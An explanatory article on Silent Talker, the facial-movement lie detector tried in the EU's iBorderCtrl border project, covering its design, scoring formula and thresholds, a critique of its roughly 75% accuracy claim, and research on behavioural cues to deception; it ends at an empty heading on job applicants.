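# Silent Talker, the lie detector behind iBorderCtrl, and its scientific critics

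## How Silent Talker was built and how it scores an answer

Silent Talker is a lie detector that analyses video of someone answering questions. Software measures small movements of the face and eyes, and artificial neural networks classify the behaviour as truthful or deceptive. Zuhair Bandar, James O'Shea, David McLean and Janet Rothwell invented it at Manchester Metropolitan University between about 2000 and 2002. It needs only a camera and a laptop, whereas the polygraph, which dates from the 1920s, needs sensors on the body for pulse, breathing and sweat, plus a trained examiner to interpret the charts.

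Silent Talker was a university project with occasional press coverage until 2018, when iBorderCtrl, a €4.5 million EU-funded research project, announced that it would try the system on volunteers at borders in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. The developers reported an accuracy of about 75%, and some academics called the premise pseudoscience. The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* describes a reporter's 2019 test of the border version, which produced a false positive.

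A false positive here is a truthful person or answer that the system classifies as deceptive. A cue to deception is any behaviour that differs on average between people who lie and people who tell the truth, though the difference may be too small to help in judging one person. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the program's outputs match the answers its builders supplied for a set of examples.

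The developers base Silent Talker on what they call micro-gestures, which are easy to confuse with micro-expressions. A micro-expression, an idea made famous by the American psychologist Paul Ekman, is a facial expression of emotion that lasts a fraction of a second and is said to escape a person who is hiding the feeling. A micro-gesture is smaller, and the developers read no emotion into it. *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of one eye going from fully open to half open. The team has not always kept to the distinction. Imperial College London's profile of O'Shea, one of its graduates, includes among its examples of micro-gestures "duping delight", a flash of a smile at getting away with a lie, which sounds much more like a micro-expression.

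### From a doctoral project to the border

MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020) gives the fullest account of Silent Talker's origins. Rothwell was a student in Leeds in 1980 when a serial killer, the "Yorkshire Ripper", murdered a woman from the dormitory next door. Police had interviewed the killer and released him nine times during the killings, and Rothwell later wondered whether a computer could have flagged something in his behaviour. Bandar, a computer scientist, became interested when a company asked him for a handheld device on which shoppers could register whether they liked a product. He thought their faces already showed it. He asked Rothwell to stay on for a doctorate and help him design software that could analyse faces.

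The inventors applied for a British patent in April 2001 and filed internationally a year later. In the US application, *Analysis of the behaviuor of a subject*, Al Bandar, McLean and colleagues (2004) claim that the method might detect stress, guilt, happiness, true pain, psychopathy and personality traits such as introversion, as well as deception.

Manchester Metropolitan University publicised the invention in early 2003. Its press release, *Intelligent lie-detector*, proposed the system for job interviews, police investigations, airport security and counter-terrorism, suggested that it could help diagnose depression and schizophrenia, and put its accuracy at over 80%. Herbert (2003), in *Truth machine means liars must keep a straight face*, reported the team's view that it could screen for hijackers and insurance cheats. CBS News' *Smile! It's You-Better-Be-Candid Camera* brought the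 story to the United States, including O'Shea's claim that trying to trick the machine only gives it more evidence of lying.

The press release quotes Rothwell on the system's "superior results". She later told MIT Technology Review that the announcement had shocked her a little because she "felt it was too early", and that a wrong verdict could be catastrophic for a person's relationships or life. She left the university in 2006 and retrained as an audiologist. When security services asked whether Silent Talker could pick out suicide bombers approaching a military checkpoint, so that soldiers could kill them first, the team refused. O'Shea explained in the Imperial College London profile that a machine should not make such decisions.

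Silent Talker took much longer to become a business than its publicity suggested. The British company register, in Companies House's *Company Overview for SILENT TALKER LIMITED (04204142)*, lists a firm with its address at the university's legal department. It began in April 2001 as Inhoco 2327 Limited, took the name Silent Talker in 2004, gave its line of business as "non-trading company" and was dissolved in May 2013. A second Silent Talker Limited appointed its first directors in April 2015, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for SILENT TALKER LIMITED (09533454)*. It launched commercially in January 2019 from a single room about a mile from the university, at a price of around $10 per minute of video, and Bandar said it was in talks with law firms, banks and insurance companies. By the end of that year Bandar and O'Shea were the only directors left, and both were still directors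 in May 2024.

In a 2012 study in Tanzania, the team filmed 80 women as they took online courses on HIV treatment and condom use, and used the software to predict which of them had understood the material. MIT Technology Review reports that the experiment led Athos Antoniades, who was helping to organise the bid for EU money that led to iBorderCtrl, to email O'Shea in 2015 and ask whether his team wanted to join.

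The bid became iBorderCtrl, a project that aimed to make checks on non-EU citizens at land borders faster and more thorough. AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl* lists biometric verification, document authentication, social media analysis and risk assessment among its components. Silent Talker became the scoring engine of the project's lie detector, the automatic deception detection system (ADDS), in which an on-screen border guard asks the questions. Two more computer scientists, Keeley Crockett and Wasiq Khan, worked with O'Shea on this version. Crockett, a former student of Bandar's, had helped to set up the company. The project ended in August 2019.

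### From video to numbers

A traveller uses ADDS at home, before the trip. According to The Intercept, the traveller logs on to a website, uploads an image of their passport, and then faces an avatar of a brown-haired man in a navy blue uniform, who asks for details such as surname and citizenship. The traveller's webcam records the answers.

The 2018 study used to train the software had a cruder setup. Volunteers looked at a still picture of the guard while a synthetic voice read out 13 questions about their identity, a friend or relative who could vouch for them, and the contents of a suitcase. A researcher clicked through the questions in a web app.

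In the 2018 procedure, the clip for each question (for example, what the traveller has packed) starts when the avatar begins to speak and stops when the traveller has finished answering, so part of it shows the traveller only listening. In the original design, the clip ran from one second before the traveller's mouth began to move until two seconds after it stopped. The border version receives 30 frames a second, each 640 by 480 pixels, and processes them in order.

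The first components to act on a frame are the object locators, which find the head, the left eye, the right eye and so on. In the early locators described by Al Bandar and colleagues, the program moved a small window outwards in a spiral from the middle of the search area and shrank the contents of each window to 12 by 10 pixels. Neural networks trained on faces and non-faces then scored the result, and a score above 0.997 counted as a face. The program searched for the eyes within the face area in much the same way.

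Khan, Crockett and colleagues later replaced the face finder with a ready-made one from OpenCV, a public library of vision software (*Deception in the eyes of deceiver*, 2021). Every later step depends on finding the face. Rothwell recalled that her version failed completely if a participant wore glasses.

Next, each pattern detector outputs 1 or 0 to indicate whether a single object is in a particular state. For the left eye, one detector outputs 1 if the eye is closed and another outputs 1 if it is half closed. If both output 0, the software treats the eye as open.

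Channel coding then records how these states vary from frame to frame. A channel is one measured feature of the face or eyes, such as blinking or blushing. A blink is a closed eye followed at once by an open one, and the early design included rules to keep the program from counting a look at the floor as a blink. The program measured blushing by comparing the redness of the face with its redness in an earlier frame.

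Khan and colleagues list 36 channels. Sixteen concern the eyes, eight for each eye: blinking, shifting, left, right, half left, half right, closed and half closed. Fifteen cover the position, movement and colour of the face, and five cover its angle. They also add gender and ethnicity, which are not behaviour, for a total of 38.

The 2018 border version also had 38 inputs. O'Shea and colleagues sort them only into eye data, face data, face angle data and "other". "Other" probably meant the same two attributes, gender and ethnicity, though this is a guess. The original design already used the interviewee's sex as an input. When gender and ethnicity are inputs, two people who make identical movements can get different scores.

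The software summarises the channels over a slot, which in the border version is one second of video, or 30 frames. According to the patent application, the value of a simple channel is the percentage of frames in which the state holds, rescaled to run from -1 to 1. By that method, a left eye that is closed in 6 of the 30 frames (20%) gets a value of -0.6. The software discards any slot that lacks channel information for the face or either eye.

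The one-second slots overlap heavily. O'Shea and colleagues drew 86,586 of them from 448 clips, or about 193 per clip. Without overlap, the average clip would have to last more than three minutes. The window must instead move forward by one or a few frames at a time, so neighbouring slots share most of their footage and are far from independent measurements.

Silent Talker reduces each second of video to a row of 38 numbers. None of them records the traveller's words or the sound of their voice.

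### From numbers to a verdict

The row goes into the deception classifier, a neural network with 38 inputs, one hidden layer and a single output. O'Shea and colleagues tried between 11 and 20 units in the hidden layer, and the largest network has only about 800 adjustable numbers. They trained the classifier on slots from 32 volunteers, of whom 15 had answered truthfully and 17 had played a part with a fake identity and a forbidden item in the suitcase. The target was -1 for truthful slots and +1 for deceptive ones, and a new slot gets a score between the two.

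The developers never specified which movements indicate lying. "We don't have a functioning model, and we don't need one," O'Shea told MIT Technology Review. Psychologists had objected to earlier methods, arguing that no single behaviour, such as averted gaze, gives a liar away. The developers responded by feeding dozens of channels into the system together and training it to find combinations that separate liars from truth-tellers.

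The 2018 paper assumes that stress, mental effort, the attempt to control one's behaviour and delight in fooling somebody go with lying and affect the face. Psychologists dispute how far that holds. But the developers do not need to know which of these states produced a given movement, or whether any did.

Al Bandar and colleagues note that guilty behaviour can cause false positives, because a person who feels guilty can behave much like a person who is lying. They proposed running a second network, trained to recognise guilt, beside the deception classifier. In the 2018 description, the second network is only "also possible", and the scoring formula uses the deception classifier alone.

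To get from slots to an answer, the software takes the mean. If a question has n valid slots, with scores d₁, d₂ and so on up to dₙ, its deception score D is

D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Two thresholds turn that into a verdict:

| Score for the question | Verdict |
|---|---|
| -0.05 or below | truthful |
| between -0.05 and +0.05 | unknown |
| +0.05 or above | deceptive |

"Unknown" is also the verdict when a question has no valid slots at all.

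In an invented example, the answer about the suitcase yields four valid slots, with scores of +0.60, -0.30, +0.20 and -0.10. Their mean is +0.10, so the verdict is deceptive, even though two of the four slots lean towards truthful. If the traveller had turned away during the first slot and the software had lost track of one eye, that slot would be invalid. The mean of the other three is about -0.07, so the verdict on the same answer would be truthful.

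A real clip has far more than four slots, so losing one would rarely matter, but losing a long stretch could. The formula doesn't account for how much footage has survived, and O'Shea and colleagues state that the software reaches its decision regardless of the number of valid slots, so even one is enough.

The thresholds are also somewhat suspect, because no theory fixes the cut-offs at 0.05. The developers set what they call initial values by hand, using data from the suitcase experiment, and planned to adjust them by hand again after the first runs of the border pilot. The "unknown" band covers a twentieth of the scale, and a question that averages +0.05 gets the same label as one that averages +0.90. The score is an average of the network's outputs, not a probability. A result of +0.10 does not mean that the traveller is 10% or 55% likely to be lying, because the formula has no step that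 converts the average into a probability.

### What reaches the border guard

After the interview, Silent Talker passes on a score and a verdict for each question and for the interview as a whole. O'Shea and colleagues give the formula for a question but none for the whole interview. In the planned final system, the avatar would also change its attitude for each new question according to the deception score of the previous one. The interview could then affect the behaviour it was measuring, since a traveller whose first answers scored badly would face an avatar with a different attitude.

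According to Khan and colleagues, a separate risk assessment module in iBorderCtrl combined the ADDS score with those from the project's other tools, including biometric checks, and classified the traveller by risk. The border guard then made the decision, with this classification as support. Intelligent Automation Network's *Can You Trick an AI Lie Detector?* calls this arrangement "human in the loop".

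The module weighted each tool by its technology readiness level, a standard rating of how close a technology is to everyday use, so a tool with a low rating had little effect on the total. If the data from a tool were poor, the module left its result out. How much a "deceptive" verdict from the avatar interview changed a traveller's overall risk would therefore have depended on how mature the project rated its own lie detector.

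## What the accuracy figure of about 75% rests on

The accuracy figure of about 75% comes from a test on at most 18 of the 32 volunteers in the 2018 suitcase experiment. The inventors had previously given higher figures. In its 2003 press release, Manchester Metropolitan University claimed over 80%, compared with 70% for the best other systems. Herbert reported a claim of 80%, compared with 60% for the polygraph. Neither source cites a study for the rivals' figures.

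### The staged theft

The press release mentions a test in which volunteers stole £10 and then denied it. Al Bandar and colleagues' patent application almost certainly describes the same experiment. Forty-one volunteers each drew a number, went into a room and opened a box containing a pair of spectacles and a £10 note. Those with odd numbers pocketed the note and had instructions not to admit it, while those with even numbers put it back. An interviewer who did not know which had happened then asked ten questions. Later each volunteer did the other task and answered the same questions again, which gave the team 78 usable videos. To motivate the liars, the team described lying as a skill in the information sheet and warned that the interviewer, their peers and a computer would scrutinise their performance.

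Al Bandar and colleagues report an accuracy of 75–85% for these early experiments. Almost every volunteer appeared once as a thief and once as an honest person, so a network could not score well just by telling people apart. The later border experiment lacked this safeguard.

The way the team divided the data is more worrying. They trained the networks on 40% of it, used 20% for validation and tested on the remaining 40%. The data were summaries of whole answers and of overlapping three-second stretches of video, and Al Bandar and colleagues do not mention keeping any volunteer out of the training data. If they divided the stretches at random, many test stretches shared footage with stretches used in training. The result would then be weak evidence of how the system performs on someone it was not trained on.

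The press release also omits how many honest volunteers the system wrongly classified as liars. It states that the system identified 80% of the liars, but that figure alone doesn't show how accurate the system is, because a system that classified everyone as a liar would identify 100% of them.

O'Shea and colleagues cite another early range, 74–87% depending on the experimental condition, from a 2006 paper by Rothwell and the other inventors in *Applied Cognitive Psychology*. The range is similar to the earlier one, and *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) gives the paper's video speed as 15 frames a second, the same as in the patent application, so the paper probably reports the staged theft too. If it does, the 2006 range is not independent support for the earlier one.

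Suen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying*, give a much lower accuracy for the original system, 43–54%, which is no better than human judgement. The only reference they cite for this is one they use elsewhere for a meta-analysis of how well humans detect lies. It may support only the comparison with humans, which would leave the 43–54% without a source. It is safer not to count the figure as a result for Silent Talker.

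### The suitcase experiment

For the border version, O'Shea and colleagues tested 32 new volunteers on a new task. All of them packed a suitcase with the same holiday items: trousers, a T-shirt, shower gel, toothpaste, a hand towel and a boxed bottle of perfume. The 15 truthful volunteers then answered the 13 questions as themselves and named a real friend or relative.

The fake identities of the 17 deceptive volunteers came with a short life history and a fake relative in the EU. A confederate, meaning someone working with the researchers, put the forbidden item in the perfume box. There were four versions of this, in decreasing order of intended emotional intensity:

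- a test tube standing in for an infectious biohazard, with a video about turning the disease into a weapon
- the same test tube without the video
- a clear packet of soap powder standing in for drugs
- seeds, as a forbidden agricultural product

The 17 volunteers were spread over four versions, so each version had only about four, and O'Shea and colleagues do not report results by version.

The interviews produced 43,051 truthful slots and 43,535 deceptive ones, or about 2,700 per person. "Deceptive" here seems to describe the volunteer's role rather than each answer. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik point out that the deceptive volunteers gave some true answers. One question, for example, asked whether they had seen any posters of prohibited items, and the researchers had shown them some. The label also covers the parts of each clip where the volunteer was only listening.

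### Why accuracy fell from 96% to 75%

O'Shea and colleagues tested their networks in two ways, with very different results.

The researchers began with ten-fold cross-validation, a standard procedure that repeatedly divides the data into portions for training and testing. They divided the data by slot rather than by volunteer, so slots from the same person could go into both portions. The largest network, with 20 hidden units, correctly classified 96.55% of truthful test slots and 96.78% of deceptive ones.

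The researchers then ran an unseen-person test, testing the system on people whose video was not used in training. In each run, they trained it on 30 volunteers and tested it on the other two, one truthful and one deceptive. The figure of about 75% comes from the average accuracy over nine such runs, which was 75.55% for truthful volunteers and 73.66% for deceptive ones.

The figure of roughly 96% is almost no evidence that the system can detect lies. Neighbouring slots share most of their footage, so many test slots would have had a near-copy in the training data even after the team removed exact duplicates. Each volunteer was also either truthful or deceptive throughout. If one deceptive volunteer blinks a lot and tends to sit with her head to one side, a network that has linked this combination to the label "deceptive" will get most of her other slots right without having learned anything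 about lying.

O'Shea and colleagues say they expected the high cross-validation scores, because a model trained this way contains some of the psychological properties of the people it classifies. Khan and colleagues later gave the same reason for avoiding cross-validation. Travellers at a border would not be in the training data, so only the test on people left out of training is relevant.

### The nine pairs

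O'Shea and colleagues published the result for each pair:

| Test pair | Truthful volunteer, % correct | Deceptive volunteer, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 57 |
| 2 | 50 | 36 |
| 3 | 50 | 100 |
| 4 | 90 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 10 |
| 6 | 72 | 100 |
| 7 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 38 | 100 |
| 9 | 80 | 60 |
| Mean | 75.55 | 73.66 |

Hardly any of the 18 scores are near 75%. Eight are perfect and five are 50% or lower, no better than tossing a coin. In pair 5 the network was right every time about the truthful volunteer and wrong nine times out of ten about the deceptive one, as one would expect from a network that labels nearly everything truthful.

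O'Shea and colleagues do not say whether the percentages count slots or whole answers. Answers seem more likely, because there were eight perfect scores, and a perfect score on slots would mean getting some 2,700 of them right for one person. If so, each percentage is based on at most 13 decisions, and it is unclear how the team treated answers classified as "unknown".

O'Shea and colleagues give no margin of error, but the table is enough to calculate a rough one. The scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 24.4 points for truthful volunteers and 34.3 for deceptive ones. For nine scores, the usual formula for a 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 2.31 standard deviations divided by the square root of nine:

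Truthful: 75.6 ± 2.31 × 24.4 / 3, or about 57% to 94%

Deceptive: 73.7 ± 2.31 × 34.3 / 3, or about 47% to 100%

So for deceptive volunteers the data are compatible with any accuracy from chance to 100%. Judging the two columns separately is a little harsh, though, because a network that leans towards one verdict will score higher in one column and lower in the other. Averaging the two members of each pair first gives a mean of 75% and an interval of about 61% to 89%, which is above chance, so the network does seem to have picked up some difference between the two groups.

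These intervals may be too narrow, because they treat the nine pairs as independent. O'Shea and colleagues picked each pair at random and do not say they avoided picking the same person twice. If they drew every pair afresh from the whole sample, the chance of nine different truthful volunteers was about 5%. Even if nobody was repeated, six truthful and eight deceptive volunteers never served as test subjects. The networks were small, so it is hard to see why the team stopped at nine runs instead of testing everyone.

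### Overfitting, thresholds and role-play

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, researchers at Cardiff University, think it very likely that the network was overfitted, meaning that it had learned peculiarities of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones.

They begin with the small number of people in the data. Most training methods assume that examples are independent, but slots from the same person are closely related, so the dataset of 86,586 slots is effectively smaller than it looks. In each unseen-person run, the slots came from only 30 people, fewer than the network's 38 inputs. If each slot is treated as a point in a space with 38 dimensions, the 30 people would form tight clusters with large empty regions between them. The training data give the network little guidance on how to classify a newcomer who falls in one of those regions.

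Overfitting would produce both the drop from 96% to 75% and the large swings between pairs. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik also suggest that overfitting is why the network beat chance in the validation experiments, but that doesn't follow for unseen people, because memorising the habits of 30 people doesn't help in judging someone else. The above-chance result needs another explanation, which could be a real effect of lying, luck in a small sample, or some other difference between the groups. For instance, the truthful and deceptive volunteers differed in their mix of sex and ethnicity, and the network probably received both as inputs.

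They also object that the team never ran newly recruited people through the system from start to finish. The "unseen" volunteers came from the same experiment as everyone else, with the same questions and picture of a guard.

O'Shea and colleagues tuned the thresholds on the same experiment they used to measure accuracy. They describe the networks as un-optimised, which makes 75% sound like a minimum, but if the percentages in the table count answers, data from the people being tested helped set the thresholds used to judge them. This can only have raised the reported accuracy, though the effect may well be small because the "unknown" band is narrow. The team also seems to have chosen the network size that did best in cross-validation, which favours networks that memorise their training data.

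I think the role-play is a more serious problem than the thresholds. Truthful volunteers gave their own names and birthplaces, while deceptive volunteers had to recall a biography they had just been given. A network could therefore separate the two groups by detecting the effort of remembering unfamiliar facts rather than lying. Actors make the same effort when rehearsing a new part, and an impostor who has lived under a false name for years may not make it at all.

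Eight of the 13 questions concern the traveller's identity or the friend who can vouch for them. A smuggler travelling on a genuine passport could answer all eight truthfully, so the experiment provides little evidence about that kind of liar. The stakes were also artificial, because participants with soap powder in their luggage did not risk arrest. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik note that other researchers have tried to make the stakes more realistic by paying bonuses to convincing liars or using recordings of real trials.

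### Did more participants help?

The developers said they needed more participants to address the fall in accuracy. O'Shea and colleagues admit that they had too little training data, and they expect a large number of participants to produce a more general model that is more accurate on people outside the training data. Al Bandar and colleagues had made the same prediction in the patent application. In 2018 the team told the press that it expected to reach 85% accuracy.

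The 2021 study by Khan and colleagues, including O'Shea and Crockett, is a reasonable test of that prediction. In it, 100 volunteers, 50 truthful and 50 deceptive, each answered 12 questions from the avatar. The two groups were better matched by sex and ethnicity than in 2018. The researchers compared a neural network with a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, and a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two classes. In each of ten runs, they trained each method on 80 people and tested it on the other 20.

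| Method | Average accuracy on unseen people | Deceptive slots missed | Truthful slots called deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 72% | 31% | 25% |
| Support vector machine | 77% | 30% | 16% |
| Random forest | 77% | 28% | 17% |

These results are for all 36 behavioural channels. With only the 24 channels that the researchers judged most important, the random forest's accuracy rose to 78% and the accuracy of the other two did not change.

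Training on 80 people instead of 30 did not visibly improve the neural network, the type of classifier that Silent Talker had always used. The random forest did slightly better than the 2018 figure, but that gain may come more from the change of method than from the extra people. The best of ten random forest runs reached 85%, and the other nine ranged from 72% to 83%.

The comparison with 2018 is inexact because Khan and colleagues scored one-second slots, whereas the 2018 percentages probably count answers. Averaging many slots into one answer should cancel some of the errors, so 72% per slot could mean a higher accuracy per answer, but how much higher is hard to guess because overlapping slots tend to be wrong together. Khan and colleagues give no accuracy for answers or whole interviews, although Silent Talker was designed to give results for those. They also chose their classifiers'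 settings through earlier trials on the same dataset, which may have raised the results a little.

I would still give the 2021 figures more weight than the 75%. They come from a larger sample, and no method scored below 68% in any run, so luck is no longer a plausible explanation for the above-chance results. But the volunteers were again playing parts. The truthful ones talked about a trip they were really planning, and the deceptive ones answered from one of four invented profiles. A larger sample with this design cannot show whether the classifiers detect lying or the effort of keeping to a script.

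## Whether a face can reveal a lie

The idea that a face can reveal a lie goes back at least to Charles Darwin, who believed in 1872 that people would struggle to hold back the signs of a strong emotion. Ekman built a theory of lying on this idea. According to *Borderline decisions?* (Minkin and Brandner, 2024), he studied video of proven liars frame by frame and concluded that they could not consciously control every facial muscle while feeling an emotion. He had earlier asked people in New Guinea, who had little contact with the West, to match words such as "sad" to pictures of Europeans. Their success suggested that emotional expressions are much the same everywhere.

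*Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014) describes the leakage hypothesis, which holds that liars with a lot to lose feel guilt, disgust or fear of being caught, and that the emotion shows involuntarily in their face or voice. If so, lies should become easier to detect as the stakes rise.

Even if emotions do leak, an observer still has to infer a lie from the emotion. An honest traveller who thinks the guard won't believe him can also be afraid. Ewout Meijer, a psychologist at Maastricht University, made a similar point about Silent Talker to MIT Technology Review. Even if software recognised expressions better than people do, he said, that wouldn't show whether anyone can infer deception from them.

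### How weak the cues are

In 2003, Bella DePaulo and colleagues published the best-known evidence against reading lies from behaviour. Their meta-analysis combined the results of many studies, with 1,338 estimates of how 158 cues differ between liars and truth-tellers. Most of the cues had little or no connection with lying.

Aldert Vrij, Maria Hartwig and Pär Anders Granhag re-examined these results in a 2019 review, which Matsumoto and Wilson quote in *Behavioral Indicators of Deception and Associated Mental States* (2023). They looked only at the 50 cues that at least six studies had examined, and found that 14 differed significantly between liars and truth-tellers. Of the 35 cues that were at least partly non-verbal, 25 showed no relationship with deception. The reviewers called the link between non-verbal cues and lying "faint and unreliable".

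The 14 cues that did differ are weak too. Researchers measure a cue's strength by d, the gap between the average liar and the average truth-teller divided by the standard deviation. Among the 14, d ranged from 0.12 for facial pleasantness to 0.55 for verbal and vocal immediacy (roughly, how direct and involved a speaker sounds). The cues with a non-verbal element had an average d of 0.26.

A rough calculation turns d into an accuracy. Suppose there are as many liars as truth-tellers, and the cue follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups. The best cut-off then classifies a share Φ(d/2) of people correctly, where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x:

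d = 0.26: Φ(0.13), or about 55%

d = 0.55: Φ(0.275), or about 61%

A typical useful cue therefore beats a coin toss by five points. The strongest one depends on speech, which Silent Talker does not record.

In a 2006 meta-analysis, Charles Bond and DePaulo found that unaided people tell lies from truths with about 54% accuracy, which is about as well as one weak cue does. According to Suen and colleagues, the same meta-analysis showed that people correctly judged 61% of truthful messages and 47% of deceptive ones. Police officers and other presumed experts are barely better, according to Hartwig and Bond. Minkin and Brandner cite a 2000 study in which trained parole officers averaged 76.7%, but one group of officers is weak evidence against hundreds of studies.

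The 54% figure measures how well people read behaviour, though, so it is not an argument against Silent Talker. Liars may give off signals that people miss, and a computer would be most useful if they do.

### Micro-expressions and high stakes

Researchers began testing micro-expressions as cues to deception only after the 2003 meta-analysis. In 2008, Stephen Porter and Leanne ten Brinke reported that micro-expressions made up 2% of all expressions. In a later study, micro-expressions did not distinguish truthful from deceitful people, however strong the emotion. According to a 2023 summary by Patterson and colleagues, quoted by Matsumoto and Wilson, the result also held for televised appeals for the return of missing relatives, half of them made by people who had murdered the relative.

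Matsumoto and Wilson think these studies looked for the wrong thing because they defined a micro-expression as lasting 1/25 of a second. In 2018 Matsumoto and Hwang filmed brief checkpoint interviews with people who did or did not have a malicious plan, and counted expressions of up to half a second. Expressions shorter than a fifth of a second were very rare. With the longer definition, they reported that micro-expressions distinguished truths from lies about the plan. This is the most favourable evidence for Ekman's idea in a setting like a border, but it comes from one of the idea's defenders, and both Matsumoto and Wilson have ties to Humintell, a company that sells training in reading expressions.

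They also argue that the 2003 meta-analysis is weak evidence about serious lies, because most of its studies involved trivial lies with no penalty for failure. Some evidence supports this. In an analysis that Matsumoto and Wilson quote, Frank and Svetieva point out that the effect for vocal pitch rises from 0.26 overall to 0.59 in studies with highly motivated speakers, and the effect for nervousness rises from 0.27 to 0.35. Where motivation was low, neither cue differed reliably between lies and truths.

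But Hartwig and Bond tested the leakage hypothesis on a larger scale, using 144 samples with a total of 9,380 liars and truth-tellers, and found that lies were about equally detectable regardless of the speaker's motivation or emotion. This may be because high stakes affect honest people too. Bond and DePaulo found that motivated speakers looked more deceptive whether or not they were lying. The larger of Frank and Svetieva's two gains is in the voice, so a system without a microphone cannot use it.

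In a field test at airports, participants prepared false stories and travelled as ordinary passengers. They were paid £60 and promised another £60 if they got through security. According to the researchers' account in The Conversation, agents who used a questioning technique caught 66% of them, while agents who looked for suspicious signs caught 3%. The agents were human, so the result doesn't show that a camera would also fail. But it suggests that Silent Talker ignores the more useful part of an interview, which is what the traveller says.

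### What scientists said about iBorderCtrl

The dispute became public in November 2018, when the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported on the border trial. The Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Den Boer en Verhoeven* (2018), a set of written questions from two Dutch MPs, quotes scientists' warning in that article that the project could lead to "pseudoscientific border control". The MPs asked the justice minister about the project's scientific basis. He replied that he did not know the details of the pilot, and referred them to border and privacy law. But he said it was too early to call the project a "success story", as the European Commission had.

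Ray Bull, a professor of criminal investigation at the University of Derby who has helped British police with interview techniques, told The Intercept that the project was "not credible". He said there was no evidence that monitoring micro-gestures accurately measures lying, and that the technology rested on "a fundamental misunderstanding of what humans do when being truthful and deceptive". Charles Honts, a psychologist at Boise State University who advises a rival lie-detection company, told MIT Technology Review that there was "almost no support" for analysing facial movement in this way and that many replication attempts had failed.

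The fullest psychological critique is Jupe and Keatley's opinion article *Airport artificial intelligence can detect deception* (2020). It contains two arguments, and the developers' reply succeeds against only one of them. The first is that micro-expressions are among the critical methods of automated deception detection, that research does not support using them to detect deception, and that testing such a system on real travellers is therefore "naïve and misinformed". This argument assumes that Silent Talker reads micro-expressions.

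Jupe and Keatley's second argument is broader, covering blinks and head turns as well as brief looks of fear. Psychologists have not identified clear and reliable cues to deception of any kind, so Jupe and Keatley question whether an AI system can be valid if it relies on cues without empirical support. However, a cue that is useless alone can still help in combination with others, so showing that each cue fails separately does not show that the system is invalid.

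### The developers' reply

The developers, O'Shea and colleagues, say that the micro-expression research is irrelevant. They write that nearly all its findings are closer to a "CKT", presumably the concealed knowledge test, which checks whether a suspect recognises details that only the culprit would know. The findings therefore "do not constitute persuasive evidence" for using the technique at border crossings. They agree with Jupe and Keatley on this.

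Weak individual cues are not a problem for Silent Talker's developers, because they built the system to learn from combinations of cues. If psychologists are wrong about what a gesture means, the error does not affect the network, because nobody programmed that meaning into it. The company told MIT Technology Review that critiques such as Meijer's were "not relevant" to Silent Talker.

Minkin and Brandner oppose using the system, but they argue that agreement on the theory behind a device is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify using it. If Silent Talker could separate lies from truths accurately enough, it arguably wouldn't matter that its theory is controversial.

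The statistics of combining cues also favour the developers. If k independent cues each have a d of 0.26, their combined d is 0.26 × √k. Ten such cues would give an accuracy of about 66%, and 27 would give 75%. Silent Talker has more channels than that, but they are far from independent (the left and right eyes usually blink together, for example), and most non-verbal cues in the 2003 meta-analysis had no detectable link to lying. However, the formula leaves out interactions between cues. A blink during a head turn might be linked to lying even if neither movement is on its own.

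Hartwig and Bond's results are consistent with this arithmetic. They collected studies that had predicted deception from two or more cues, and found an average accuracy of nearly 70%. The cues included the content of speech, written words, the voice and general impressions such as nervousness, so Matsumoto and Wilson go too far in treating this as evidence about non-verbal behaviour. Hartwig and Bond also left out machine-learning studies. Their finding makes it plausible that a combination of cues can work, but they did not test whether the face alone is enough or whether a neural network can find the right combination.

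### What a system without a theory needs

The reply is less convincing as an account of Silent Talker's history. Minkin and Brandner note that Rothwell and her co-inventors used the word "microexpression" in their 2006 paper and explicitly took its definition from Ekman. O'Shea told MIT Technology Review that the justification for the facial channels comes from the psychology of deception. So critics have some basis for linking Silent Talker to Ekman, even if the border version does not look for the expressions he described.

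Silent Talker also depends on the assumptions that liars share some pattern of movement that truth-tellers lack, and that this pattern is the same in the people in the training data and the people at the border. Vera Wilde, an academic who campaigned against iBorderCtrl, said that O'Shea does have a theory, but that it's "just a bad theory."

A theory would help the developers predict where the system will fail. If they knew that the network responds to mental effort, they could expect it to misjudge an honest traveller answering in a second language and to miss a smuggler with a well-rehearsed story. If they knew that it responds to fear, they would expect different mistakes. Since they don't know which it responds to, they can only find out whether it works on tired travellers, nervous travellers or practised liars by testing it on them.

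Because the developers have given up the theory, their case depends entirely on realistic testing, where they have the least evidence. Their published accuracy figures come from volunteers playing roles. Minkin and Brandner report that the results of the trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia have not been made public.

### The camera-speed objection

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik raise a more technical problem. They put the length of a micro-expression at between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second, and note that researchers typically film them at 200 frames a second. The original Silent Talker used 15 frames a second and the border version uses 30. The number of frames that would catch an expression follows directly:

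| Frames per second | Expression of 1/25 s | Expression of 1/5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 or 1 | 3 |
| 30 | 1 or 2 | 6 |
| 200 | 8 | 40 |

A camera that records 15 frames a second could miss the shortest expressions, because they could fall between two frames. This is a serious objection to anyone who claims to read micro-expressions with such a camera, as the inventors did when they described their system in 2006.

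The objection about frame rate is much weaker against the border version. Most of the channels record events slower than micro-expressions, such as which way the eyes are pointing, and the software summarises them over a whole second. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik overlook this difference because they treat micro-gestures and micro-expressions as the same thing. The frame rate may still be too low for the fastest channels, because an eye can pass through "half closed" in a frame or two. If Matsumoto and Hwang are right that the useful expressions last up to half a second, 30 frames a second would give up to 15 images of each, so the objection is somewhat weaker even for micro-expressions.

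However, if Silent Talker does not read micro-expressions, the objection does not apply to it, but its developers also cannot cite a positive result like Matsumoto and Hwang's as evidence for it.

### A newer system, tested on job applicants

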